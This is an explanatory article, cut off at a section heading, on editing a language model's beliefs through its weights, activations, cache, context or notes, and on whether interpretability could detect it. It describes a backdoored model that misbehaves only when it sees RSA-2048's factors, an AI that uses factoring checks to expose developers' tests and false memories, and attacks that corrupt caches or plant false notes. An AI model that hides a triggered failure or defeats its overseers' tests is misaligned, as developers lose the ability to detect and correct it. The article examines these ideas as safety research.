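# Can an AI system alter its own beliefs by editing its runtime memory, and could interpretability detect it?

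## What is a model's runtime memory, and what counts as a belief?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Like any program, it runs on stored numbers. Training sets some of them in advance, and others exist only while the model works on a request. Someone who can edit these numbers can change the model's output, and perhaps also what it treats as true. Could someone change one chosen belief without changing the others? Could an AI system do this to itself, and could an outside observer detect it? These questions belong mostly to interpretability, the field that studies what the numbers inside a neural network represent.

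Runtime memory is everything a running model computes from: its weights (the learned numbers), its activations (the temporary numbers it computes for one input), cached results from earlier computations, the text of the current conversation, and any external notes it can read.

### A small fact to tamper with

The number 8633 is the product of two primes, 89 and 97. To find them by trial division, one divides 8633 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on up the list of primes, and the first success comes at the twenty-fourth prime, 89. To check them takes one multiplication. (There is a shortcut in this case: 8633 = 93² − 4² = (93 − 4) × (93 + 4). It works quickly because the two factors lie close together.)

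The belief that 8633 = 79 × 107 is false, because the product is 8453, but a hasty check would miss the error. The last digit is right, since 9 × 7 = 63. Adding up the digits doesn't reveal the error either, since 8633 and 8453 both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 9. The two numbers also differ by only 180, about 2 percent. Dividing by 11 exposes the error (8633 leaves a remainder of 9, and 8453 leaves 5), and so does multiplying 79 by 107.

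The claim that 8633 = 79 × 107 could not have been true, unlike a false claim about a capital city. Since 79 × 107 is 8453, the claim implies that 8633 = 8453, and so that 180 = 0. A system can keep this belief only if it never works out certain consequences.

### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the dimensions of gpt-oss-120b, a convenient example because anyone can download its weights.

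Suppose a user asks it for the prime factors of 8633. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of 2,880 numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. The model has 36 layers, and each makes two additions to the stream x (leaving out some rescaling):

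x ← x + attention(x)

x ← x + MLP(x)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Information in it persists unless a later layer deletes it. Whatever an early layer adds about the number 8633 therefore stays available to later layers, as would a vector that an outsider inserted.

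Attention moves information between tokens. The network computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from the residual stream at each position i. It compares qᵢ with the key kⱼ at every position j up to and including i, and converts the matches into weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to 1. It then computes the weighted sum Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at position i. This lets the position where the answer is about to appear use information from the position of the digits of 8633.

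The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on each position separately. In gpt-oss-120b, it accounts for 114.7 billion of the 116.8 billion weights. Each layer splits this step into 128 "experts" and picks four of them for each token, so only about 5.1 billion weights take part in producing any one token.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Between tokens, it discards most of what the network computed. It keeps the new token and the keys and values from each layer, which it stores in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the earlier tokens again. For gpt-oss-120b, the cache holds 36,864 numbers per token (8 keys and 8 values of 64 numbers each, in 36 layers), although half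 the layers attend only to the most recent 128 tokens and don't need older entries.

In an undisturbed run, the weights and the text determine everything in the cache, so anyone with both could recompute it, apart from small rounding differences.

### How long each part lasts, and who can write to it

| Part of runtime memory | How long it lasts | Who can normally write to it | What a change there affects |
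|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | The developer; with open weights, anyone for their own copy | Every conversation that runs on that copy |
| Residual stream and other activations | One pass through the layers | Only the network's own arithmetic | The token in progress, and later ones through the cache |
| Key-value cache | From one response to about a day | The software that runs the model | Later tokens that attend to the changed entries |
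| Context | One conversation, or until the software trims it | Users, developers, tools, and the model through its output | Everything the model generates afterwards in that conversation |
| External notes | Until someone deletes them | Users, applications, and the model by request | Every later conversation that loads them |

The cache can outlive the request that created it. OpenAI's developer documentation on prompt caching gives a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes for GPT-5.6 and later models, or 12 hours if the customer pays for it, and a maximum of 24 hours for some earlier models. A later request reuses a cache entry only if its opening text matches exactly and it reaches the machine that holds the entry. So an altered entry could in principle affect several requests that begin with the same text.

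In *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025) added noise to cached keys, erased them or rotated them, which changed the models' later output even though the prompt and the weights stayed the same. *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025) describes a more directed attack, which overwrites a block of the cached history with values from a different topic. Both methods are much coarser than swapping one pair of factors for another. Direct changes to the cache like these also require system-level access, according to *HijackKV* (2026).

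The context is the text a model can currently read, including its own earlier reasoning. In gpt-oss-120b it can hold up to 131,072 tokens. OpenAI tells developers to remove the model's reasoning from past turns of a conversation, so not all of the context lasts. If the model works out 89 × 97 in its reasoning and leaves the factors out of its answer, they won't be in the context when the next turn starts.

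External notes fill that gap. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a setup in which the model, Claude, asks to create or change a file and the customer's application carries out the request. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, begins each session with a fresh context and relies on instructions from the user and notes that Claude writes itself, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Users of the ordinary chat product can also open their saved files, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that a correction in one file carries over to every later conversation. A false line about 8633 would carry over in the same way, but the model would read it as text, which it can doubt or check.

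### What counts as a belief

A belief, in the sense that matters for editing, is a state that makes a model answer, reason and act as if a claim were true across many situations. A model that falsely believes 8633 = 79 × 107 would give those factors when a user asks for them and use them in a program that needs them. It would infer that 8634 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 79. It would also deny that 89 divides 8633, because a number has only one prime factorisation. A model that recites "79 × 107" when asked one way but divides by 89 when asked another way has picked up little more than a verbal habit.

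In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase and colleagues (2021) included a requirement of this kind in early tests of belief updating. A change to one belief should carry over to the beliefs it entails and leave unrelated beliefs unchanged.

Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) ask for more than this. In *Are language models rational?*, they argue that not every internal state that represents something is a belief, because belief has truth as its standard of correctness. Hase gives an example in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*: tracks in the snow carry information about a wolf, but the snow doesn't know anything about the wolf. On the rival view, which Hase credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, beliefs are informational states that explain behaviour in combination with desires. Filan asks why someone who only wants to understand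 a model should care about anything beyond that. Hase answers that predictions from beliefs and desires are less noisy when the beliefs aim at truth and stay separate from the desires. That seems right, but the behavioural definition is enough for judging a memory edit, because if the edit reliably changes the model's answers, inferences and actions, whoever made it has got what they wanted, whether or not the edited state counts as a belief.

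The more troublesome objection is that there may be no single state to alter, only a loose collection of belief-like tendencies that show up under different prompts. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that a simple question-answering system built on a language model does not, strictly speaking, have beliefs, since the bare model only generates likely continuations of text. He allowed that the idea makes sense for a larger system around the model. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, clarified that his concern was the use and misuse of words, not metaphysics, and tied the idea of belief to behaviour. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers the term "quasi-belief" for use while the debate continues. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not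 it has real beliefs.

How loose the collection is can be measured, at least in part. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave several models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 differently worded questions about every case. Some called for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then fitted one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, to each case as the supposed degree of belief, and tested whether the z inferred from some answers predicted the others. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed

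logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. Under this formula a stronger belief can only make a yes more likely, so z cannot fit arbitrary behaviour.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons, against 50 percent by chance. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions often depended on whether the same choice appeared as a bet or as a probability threshold. The objection is therefore serious for weaker models but much less so for highly capable ones. However, these were all one-off decisions about uncertain matters, and none involved arithmetic, where a model can calculate the answer. Smolin and Wilder also concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

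They also looked at whether a belief belongs to the weights or to one running instance. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers was associated with which round came before. Two instances with identical weights can thus hold different beliefs because their contexts differ. In Chalmers's view, a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, not to the weights or the hardware. If he is right, editing the context or the cache changes the beliefs of one such entity, while editing the weights can change the beliefs of all of them.

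### Tools for reading and changing these states

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as truth, from activations. In Hase's example, researchers run images with and without stripes through a network and train a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, which gives them a direction that measures how stripy an image is. Activation steering adds a vector to a running model's activations to change its behaviour. Model editing changes the weights so that the model treats one chosen fact differently, but it takes separate tests to establish how deeply the model holds the new belief.

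### Who might make the edit

The developers have the most access because they hold the weights and run the software, which lets them write to any part of runtime memory. Many of their changes are routine corrections.

An outside attacker has to break into the serving machines to reach a hosted model's weights or cache. It is much easier to plant a false sentence in a web page or notes file that the model will later read. With an open-weight model, the attacker can freely alter a private copy, but that copy misleads only the people who run it. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot revoke access to such a model once it is released.

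The third possible editor is the system itself, but its ordinary errors don't count as tampering. Tampering is a change to runtime memory that comes from outside the system's normal processing of its inputs. If a model miscalculates and writes "79 × 107 = 8633" in its reasoning, it has made a mistake, whereas the same line inserted by someone else is tampering. The text is identical in both cases, and only its provenance (where the stored value came from) differs. In normal operation, a model writes only tokens. Those tokens extend its context, the software adds the matching keys and values to the cache, and an application may save some of the text as notes. To write directly to its own weights or activations, the system would need a tool or level of access beyond writing tokens in this way.

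## Why is factoring the standard example?

Factoring came into AI safety as a problem for testing. Before releasing a model, developers can search for inputs that make it misbehave and train it to do better on them. In adversarial training, a second program searches for these inputs, and the training process penalises the model for each failure found. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, pointed out that this cannot work if the model misbehaves only on an input that nobody can produce.

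### A trigger that no tester can type in

Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two unknown primes that RSA Laboratories published for a factoring contest. A model could search every input for two numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048, misbehave if it finds them, and behave well otherwise. It can check a pair with one multiplication, without knowing the factors beforehand, but a tester would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce the input. Testers could therefore understand the rule perfectly and still never see the bad behaviour. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, adds that somebody will probably publish the factors one day, and a deployed model could then come across them.

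The number has to be one that the testers cannot factor. They would factor 8633 into 89 and 97 within seconds and paste those in, and if they had made a huge number themselves by multiplying two primes, they would already know its factors. Hubinger also mentions the date as a possible trigger, which is simpler, but testers can fake a date. A text whose SHA-512 hash (a 512-bit fingerprint) is all zeros would be even harder to produce and may not exist, whereas with RSA-2048 the testers know that a triggering input exists.

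Random misbehaviour is much easier to deal with. Suppose a model fails with some fixed but unknown probability on each use, and that every probability seemed equally likely beforehand. If it passes m independent tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next n uses is

n / (m + n + 1).

A million clean tests would therefore leave about a 1 percent chance of a failure in the next 10,000 uses, and more tests would lower that chance further. But the formula assumes that the tests resemble the later uses. If a model fails only when its input contains the factors, another million tests without them would not make a failure any less likely.

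### Has anyone factored RSA-2048?

Nobody had publicly done so by the end of November 2026, but there were rumours. On 24 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote on his blog that he had repeatedly heard that OpenAI and Anthropic had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number's length. He later struck out the comment and asked people not to cite it as confirmation, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026). Neither company has published such an algorithm. Even a proven one might be too slow for numbers of this size.

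The largest public result is much smaller. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reports that Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the factors of RSA-896, an 896-bit number, in September 2026. Claude helped adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Earlier that month, Eric Lu of Cognition had factored the 862-bit RSA-260. That took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu used an established method, the number field sieve, which needs steeply more computation as the number gets larger.

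Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives a baseline of about 2¹¹² operations for a 2048-bit number. A machine performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would need around 165 million years. The new attack lowers the baseline to 2⁹⁰ operations, but the attacker has to send billions of queries to a device that holds the secret key, so it doesn't help with a contest number that nobody is known to use as a key.

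A large enough quantum computer could factor far faster by running Shor's algorithm. Estimates of the size needed fell from 20 million qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) in 2019 to under a million in 2025, according to ScienceAlert's *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer*. A group in Sydney has since proposed a figure below 100,000. Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, called it entirely plausible, though he had not checked the details. For machines built from individual atoms, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives about 67,000 or 102,000 qubits for RSA-2048, depending on how much of the work runs in parallel.

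*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives the lowest of these estimates, 22,593 superconducting qubits running for 3.14 days. It assumes that each qubit can go 100 years without one type of error, but Alice & Bob, the company behind the estimate, has managed 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If qubits go only about an hour between such errors, the machine needs roughly 45,000 of them, and nobody has built a machine of either size.

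If someone publishes the factors, testers can paste them in and this trigger will stop working. Christiano's point would still hold for any other puzzle whose answer is hard to find and easy to check.

### Describing the input instead of producing it

Christiano's own way around the problem was to let the tester describe a bad input instead of producing one, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description. Hubinger's post develops this proposal, called relaxed adversarial training, in detail.

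Christiano set two conditions. If the model would behave unacceptably on some describable input, the tester should be able to find the description easily. And it should still be easy enough for a good model to pass. The second condition rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which build the failure into the wording. (An honest mistake counts as acceptable behaviour, so a model that gets a factorisation wrong passes.)

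Hubinger replaces the ban on unfair descriptions with a weighting by probability. For a description α, he approximates the risk as

P(misbehaviour in deployment) ≈ max over α of P(α) × P(misbehaviour | α).

If the overseer expects the factors to appear in one input per million and thinks the model would misbehave on 90 percent of those, the estimate is about 900 failures per billion inputs. A far-fetched description adds little to this estimate because its probability, P(α), is tiny.

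The difficulty is now in the last term, because the overseer must estimate what the model would do with the factors without running it on them. Hubinger's overseer starts out unsure and accepts a model only if it can see enough of the model's workings to rule the failure out. Hubinger concludes that the proposal has little chance without a transparency method of this kind. He wants the method to reveal, among other things, what the model knows but doesn't state and what conditions its behaviour depends on. Someone searching for an edited belief would need the same information.

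### Editing the model as if it had seen the factors

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposes replacing the description with a direct edit to the activations. The proposal uses two programs, the Agent (the model in training) and the Surgeon. The Agent processes an ordinary input. The Surgeon inspects the resulting activations and searches for a change, such as adding 5 to one neuron, that makes the Agent perform as badly as possible. Training then adjusts the Agent's weights so that it behaves well despite the change.

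The Surgeon doesn't need the factors of RSA-2048 to trigger the bad behaviour in Christiano's model. Somewhere between the check and the bad behaviour there may be an activation that records whether the check succeeded, and the Surgeon only has to switch it on. This plants a false belief that the factors are present, without specifying what they are. Christiano had given a reason to expect that an edit like this would be possible. If a part of the network never does anything during training, training cannot make it competent, so a dangerous failure has to draw on parts that are active on ordinary inputs.

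The edit works only if the rest of the network relies on the recorded result. If the model multiplied the two numbers again before acting, the Surgeon would have no numbers to supply and would have to overwrite the result of that check too.

Jermyn saw that an unrestricted Surgeon would always win, because it could push the last layer towards any forbidden word. Winning this way would reveal nothing about the Agent, so he suggested keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10 percent of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change.

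A commenter objected to the size limit, using RSA-2048 as an example. Suppose the activation that records the check sits near 0 and has to reach 50 before the model misbehaves. A Surgeon that can add at most 5 to any activation cannot raise that one to 50 directly. It would have to make small changes to the many activations that feed into that one, and finding the right combination might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter proposed limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could add 50 to one activation or 5 to each of ten.

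Jermyn agreed that there was a problem and suggested deriving the limit from the Agent's weights. If inputs and weights are around 1, with N neurons in each of d layers, no activation should much exceed Nᵈ. This bound is far too loose to be useful on its own, because for gpt-oss-120b (2,880 numbers and 36 layers) it is more than 10¹²⁴. He also gave a tighter bound, based on how much each layer's weights can magnify their input, and accepted that the Surgeon should be penalized for large edits. The budget seems the better answer for a single switch, but it doesn't settle how large a budget can be before edits within it break harmless models too.

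Another commenter doubted that finding the right internal edit is any easier than finding a bad input. It surely is easier for a model with a single internal switch, because finding the bad input would require factoring RSA-2048. It may not be easier for a model that scrambles its internal calculations. Jermyn also thought the method had to begin before a model learned to deceive. Later experiments moved from edits that degrade good behaviour in general to edits aimed at specific failures, as in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

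### Soares on false memories of successful checks

In Christiano's example, factoring protects a model's bad behaviour from its testers. In *Distinguishing test from training* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes an AI that uses factoring to protect its beliefs from its developers.

Soares was arguing against a safety proposal to train an advanced AI inside a series of simulations. The AI could never be sure it had reached the real world, so it would keep behaving well in case this was another test. Soares replied that reality is easy to recognise, partly because it contains far more computing power than the AI itself uses. The AI can confirm this by running demanding calculations. The developers could respond by intercepting each check and inserting a memory that it had succeeded.

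Soares's AI then uses the computing power it supposedly has to factor a large RSA number, and makes many of its later thoughts and actions depend on the factors. These work if the factors are right, but many go wrong if the developers made the factors up without doing the calculation.

He doesn't describe a mechanism, but encryption can provide one. Suppose the AI encrypts its notes with an RSA key based on 8633, which is far too small for real use. To encrypt a note, written as a number, it raises the number to the fifth power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 8633, so the note 2 becomes 32. To decrypt it, the AI raises 32 to a secret power d and again keeps the remainder. This works if 5d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), where p and q are the prime factors of 8633.

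The correct factors, 89 and 97, give (p − 1)(q − 1) = 8448 and d = 5069, and the note decrypts to 2. The false factors, 79 and 107, give 8268 and d = 4961, and the note decrypts to 3739. Whoever planted the false factors also has to forge the decrypted note and every other result that depends on them.

Soares concedes that the developers might still succeed by cutting the links between the factors and the AI's behaviour and then faking the checks on those links. But he thinks they would have to understand the AI's mind very well, and that the task would get harder as the AI became more capable and combined its knowledge in new ways. He argues that anyone who understood a mind that well could build a friendly AI that didn't need to be fooled.

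No one disputes the factoring step in the eleven comments under the LessWrong copy. One commenter disputes the claim about the size of reality, estimating that a future civilisation could run a perfect simulation for 100 million years with about a quadrillionth of the resources it could reach. Even if that is right, it doesn't help a present-day developer. Another raises "last Thursdayism", the old sceptical idea that the world began last Thursday with everyone's memories already in place. This is more relevant here, because linking a result to other memories exposes a false past only if that past is inconsistent. A third suggests keeping the AI in a simulation permanently, as an experimental subject, and asks whether interpretability could detect that the AI had noticed it was in one.

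Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky return to the subject in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It keeps most of the 2022 list but drops the factoring. It also points out that current models can often tell when someone is testing them, which doesn't require difficult arithmetic.

### Which steps need a very capable AI?

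The false key would fail even in a system with no intelligence. A simple program that stored 79 and 107 and used them to unlock a note would also get 3739. The same failure would happen in any system that reuses a stored result together with something the editor hasn't changed. If the system never uses the factors again, or only repeats them to a user, nothing goes wrong.

An editor can also avoid the contradiction by changing more. If every copy of 8633 becomes 8453, then 79 × 107 is correct and a key built from the new number works. Old notes encrypted with 8633 would still reveal the change, as would a copy of the number on a machine the editor cannot reach. The belief is therefore protected by the amount of material outside the editor's control, and even a very ordinary system can have a lot of it.

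Soares's argument needs another condition, which is that the AI must choose a number whose factors the developers don't know. If the developers supply a number they made by multiplying two known primes, they can insert the true factors as the result of a calculation that never happened. Every later use of the factors will then succeed, even though the memory of the calculation is false. The AI must also be able to factor the number, which rules out RSA-2048 with publicly known methods. Even then, the developers could pay for the calculation themselves, at a cost of about $414,000 for a number the size of RSA-260. A correct answer therefore shows that somebody spent the computing power, but not that the AI is in the real world.

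The AI must be capable enough to suspect tampering, devise the check, spread the factors through its own work and interpret the failures correctly. Human engineers could do some of this for it, for example by writing software that locks a model's notes with such a key. Interpreting the failures is harder to hand over. A garbled note might result from tampering, but it might equally result from a software bug or an arithmetic mistake, and a weak model could dismiss it.

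Soares's claim about mastery is most convincing for an AI that uses the factors in ways nobody could list in advance, because the editor would then have to keep forging results for as long as the AI runs. It is much weaker for a system with a few predictable uses. Even with a capable AI, the editor might find it easier to make the AI less suspicious of failures than to forge every result. That would probably damage its ability to catch its own mistakes in other work, and the damage might reveal the edit.

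## Is a factoring result stored or recomputed?

A false pair of factors survives only as long as the model doesn't work out the true pair again. How likely it is to do so depends partly on how it first got the factors 89 and 97. It may have memorised them in training, computed them within its layers, worked them out in written reasoning, or run a program and kept the output. All four methods can produce the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

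### Four routes to 89 × 97

If the model memorised 8633 = 89 × 97 from a table of factorisations in its training data, the fact is stored in its weights, and an editor has to change the weights that produce it. There may be several copies, because a table of factors and a list of products could have left separate traces. The true answer comes back if the editor misses a copy, or if the model checks the false answer by multiplying 79 by 107, which does not give 8633.

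A model can also reach the answer during one pass through its layers, without writing anything down. Multiplying 89 by 97 this way is fairly easy. Factoring 8633 is harder, since trial division takes twenty-four attempts and gpt-oss-120b has only 36 layers. The model would have to try many divisors at once, or guess a likely pair and check it. There is no stored result to overwrite, so the editor has to change the activations every time the model factors the number, or damage the weights that do the arithmetic. Once the editor stops changing the activations, the next calculation gives the true answer, unless the model copies a false one already in the text.

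If the model writes out its reasoning, the line "89 × 97 = 8633" stays in the context and the cache, so later steps can copy the factors instead of calculating them. To make the model believe a false result, an editor has to change that line, its cached entries and the working above it. For example, if the edited line gave 79 as a factor, an earlier note that 8633 leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 79 would contradict it. The model can find that 79 is not a factor by rereading that note or repeating the division.

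A model with access to a factoring program can run it and save the output. If an editor changes only the saved output, the false answer lasts until the model runs the program again. Changing the program itself is more effective because every new run repeats the false answer, but the model can still multiply 79 by 107 without the program.

A model that calculates a number's factors and writes them down has a stored result, but it may still recalculate them, depending on the task and its habits. To test whether a model memorised the factors of 8633, a researcher can ask it to factor that number and similar ones, such as 8549 (83 × 103) and 8249 (73 × 113), without writing out any working. If it gets only 8633 right, that would suggest it memorised those factors. Success on all of them would point to calculation, though the model could also have memorised a long table.

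### How models calculate within their layers

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum at around 92. Another looked up the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they gave 95. The estimate only has to be right to within about 5, because only one number in ten ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. A model's account of its own calculation is therefore poor evidence of how it reached the answer.

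In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that do arithmetic in four open models, the largest of which was Llama3-70B. They gave the models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activation with its value from a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much this changed the answer. In Llama3-8B, their main model, they identified a small set of components that preserved 96 percent of the model's performance when they replaced everything else with average values. From layer 16 onwards, a probe could read the answer at the final position.

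Most of the calculation took place in the MLP steps. Leaving out some detail, the output of an MLP is

y = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ,

where x is the incoming vector, kᵢ is the pattern that neuron i responds to, vᵢ is what it adds to the residual stream, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each neuron therefore works like a small rule: if the input matches this pattern, make these answers more likely. One neuron in layer 24 responded to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others responded to remainders, such as whether a number is even, or to patterns of digits.

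About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to get the sums right, and the researchers could assign 91 percent of these to a rule of this kind. Accuracy on the sums a rule applied to was 95 percent, and switching off all of that rule's neurons lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points, so the other rules often still produced the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between a proper algorithm and memorisation, because the model has memorised many rules but not every sum.

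Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a more orderly method in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent a number as a point on a helix, or spiral, and proposed that the models add by rotating around it, much as one adds hours on a clock. The representation repeats with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which capture whether the number is even and what its last digit is, and a separate component tracks its size. The helix also matters for multiplication, but the proposed method is for addition.

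Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes a similar calculation in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in one pass. It can do this without having been taught that particular answer. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that are good at arithmetic divide the work clearly between attention, which moves the numbers to where the model needs them, and the MLPs, which combine them. Models that are bad at arithmetic lack this division.

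The bag of heuristics and the helix are competing explanations of how the model does arithmetic. Under either explanation, the network doesn't store the product of 89 and 97 before someone asks for it, so an editor would have no stored answer to change.

### Why 79 × 107 looks right

The false factorisation would likely pass checks like these. Rounding each factor to the nearest ten gives 80 × 110 = 8800 for the false pair and 90 × 100 = 9000 for the true one, so the false pair's estimate is closer to 8633. The false pair's product also has the correct last digit.

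Rules based on remainders do little better. The error of 180 is divisible by 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, so 8633 and the real product, 8453, have the same remainder when divided by any of these numbers. Features that repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10 therefore cannot distinguish them. The smallest divisor that gives different remainders is 7, with a remainder of 2 for 8633 and 4 for 8453.

The rough size and last digit of the answer are enough to solve a two-digit addition, but they leave many candidates for a product this large. Forty-one numbers ending in 3 lie within 200 of 8633, including 8633 itself. Identifying the right one would require a size estimate accurate to within about 5, or 0.06 percent.

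Full multiplication leaves no room for doubt:

79 × 107 = 7900 + 553 = 8453

89 × 97 = 8010 + 623 = 8633

A model might accept the false factors on a quick impression but would reject them if it wrote out two lines of working. An editor has more reason to worry about whether the model checks them than about how good it is at arithmetic.

### Does arithmetic behave like memory?

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to remove memorised text from a model without harming its reasoning. They used OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public. Their method uses curvature, which is how sharply the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) rises after a small change to the weights in a particular direction. Average curvature is high for directions that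 many inputs share and low for a direction that matters only for a single memorised passage, because changing the weights in that direction barely affects the loss on other inputs.

To estimate this for a weight matrix W, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model. They recorded the activations a entering the matrix and the gradients g at its output, which show how the loss would respond to a change there. They then computed two averages,

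A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ],

and split W into components uᵢvⱼᵀ, where uᵢ is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ and vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ. The estimated curvature of each component is λᵢμⱼ. In three late layers they kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60 percent of the total, and set the rest to zero.

Before the edit, the model recited 99.9 percent of a set of memorised passages word for word. Afterwards it recited 3.4 percent. Its logical reasoning scores were 95 to 106 percent of their original level, depending on the test, and its scores on questions that came with a source text were 93 to 99 percent. Its scores fell to between 74 and 86 percent of their original level on factual questions without a source, and to between 66 and 74 percent on maths.

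The damage was sometimes very specific. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same working as the original model, including the correct 80 and 160, but then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised its sums. A model of this size may have memorised many arithmetic problems, or exact calculation may depend on directions in the weights that few other tasks use. The second explanation fits the bag of heuristics well, since a rule for results between 150 and 180 is useless for almost all text and would probably have low average curvature. Either way, "stored in the weights" and "computed" are not opposites, because the rules for a calculation are stored in the weights too, and some of them appear to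 be as easy to damage as facts.

A memorised factorisation of 8633 might be especially fragile because it must be rare in training data. In the same experiment, the edit barely affected facts that appear often in training data, such as the largest city in a country, but it reduced accuracy on the names of company chief executives by 78 percent.

It may also be possible to see whether a model is reasoning or recalling. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations on questions that need reasoning and subtracted the average on questions that need recall. How far a new question's activations lay along the resulting direction correlated strongly (0.84 in LLaMA3-8B) with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed. Adding this direction to the activations could also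 improve the model's reasoning. However, the ratings describe the type of question rather than how the model answers it. "What are the factors of 8633?" looks like a reasoning question even when the model has memorised the answer, so the direction wouldn't necessarily show whether the model recalled the factors or computed them.

### When the answer ignores the working

Editing a model's written reasoning works only if the model uses what is written. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, tested this on two-digit multiplication. They told three models to write out two partial products and add them. For 89 × 97, these would be 89 × 7 = 623 and 89 × 90 = 8010.

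The researchers then changed one partial product by up to 9 and let the model continue. If they change 623 to 628, a model that uses the partial products will write 8638, but one that gets the answer some other way may still write 8633. They used many such trials to train a probe to predict, just before the model writes the sum, whether it will use the partial products.

In 23.6 percent of cases for Qwen3-8B and 15.8 percent for Gemma2-9B, the working added up correctly but, according to the probe, the answer didn't come from it. Hong and colleagues describe these answers as recalled directly from the weights, but their test can't establish that, because a model that recalculated the product within its layers would also ignore the altered working. Either way, editing the visible working is sometimes not enough to change the answer, because the true answer can reach the output without passing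 through the text.

Further training made models' outputs depend more on their written working. In cases where training made a model's working match its calculation, altering a partial product changed the output 72 percent of the time, up from 29 percent. This helps anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, but it also gives more power to anyone who can edit that reasoning.

### Changing one answer or breaking multiplication

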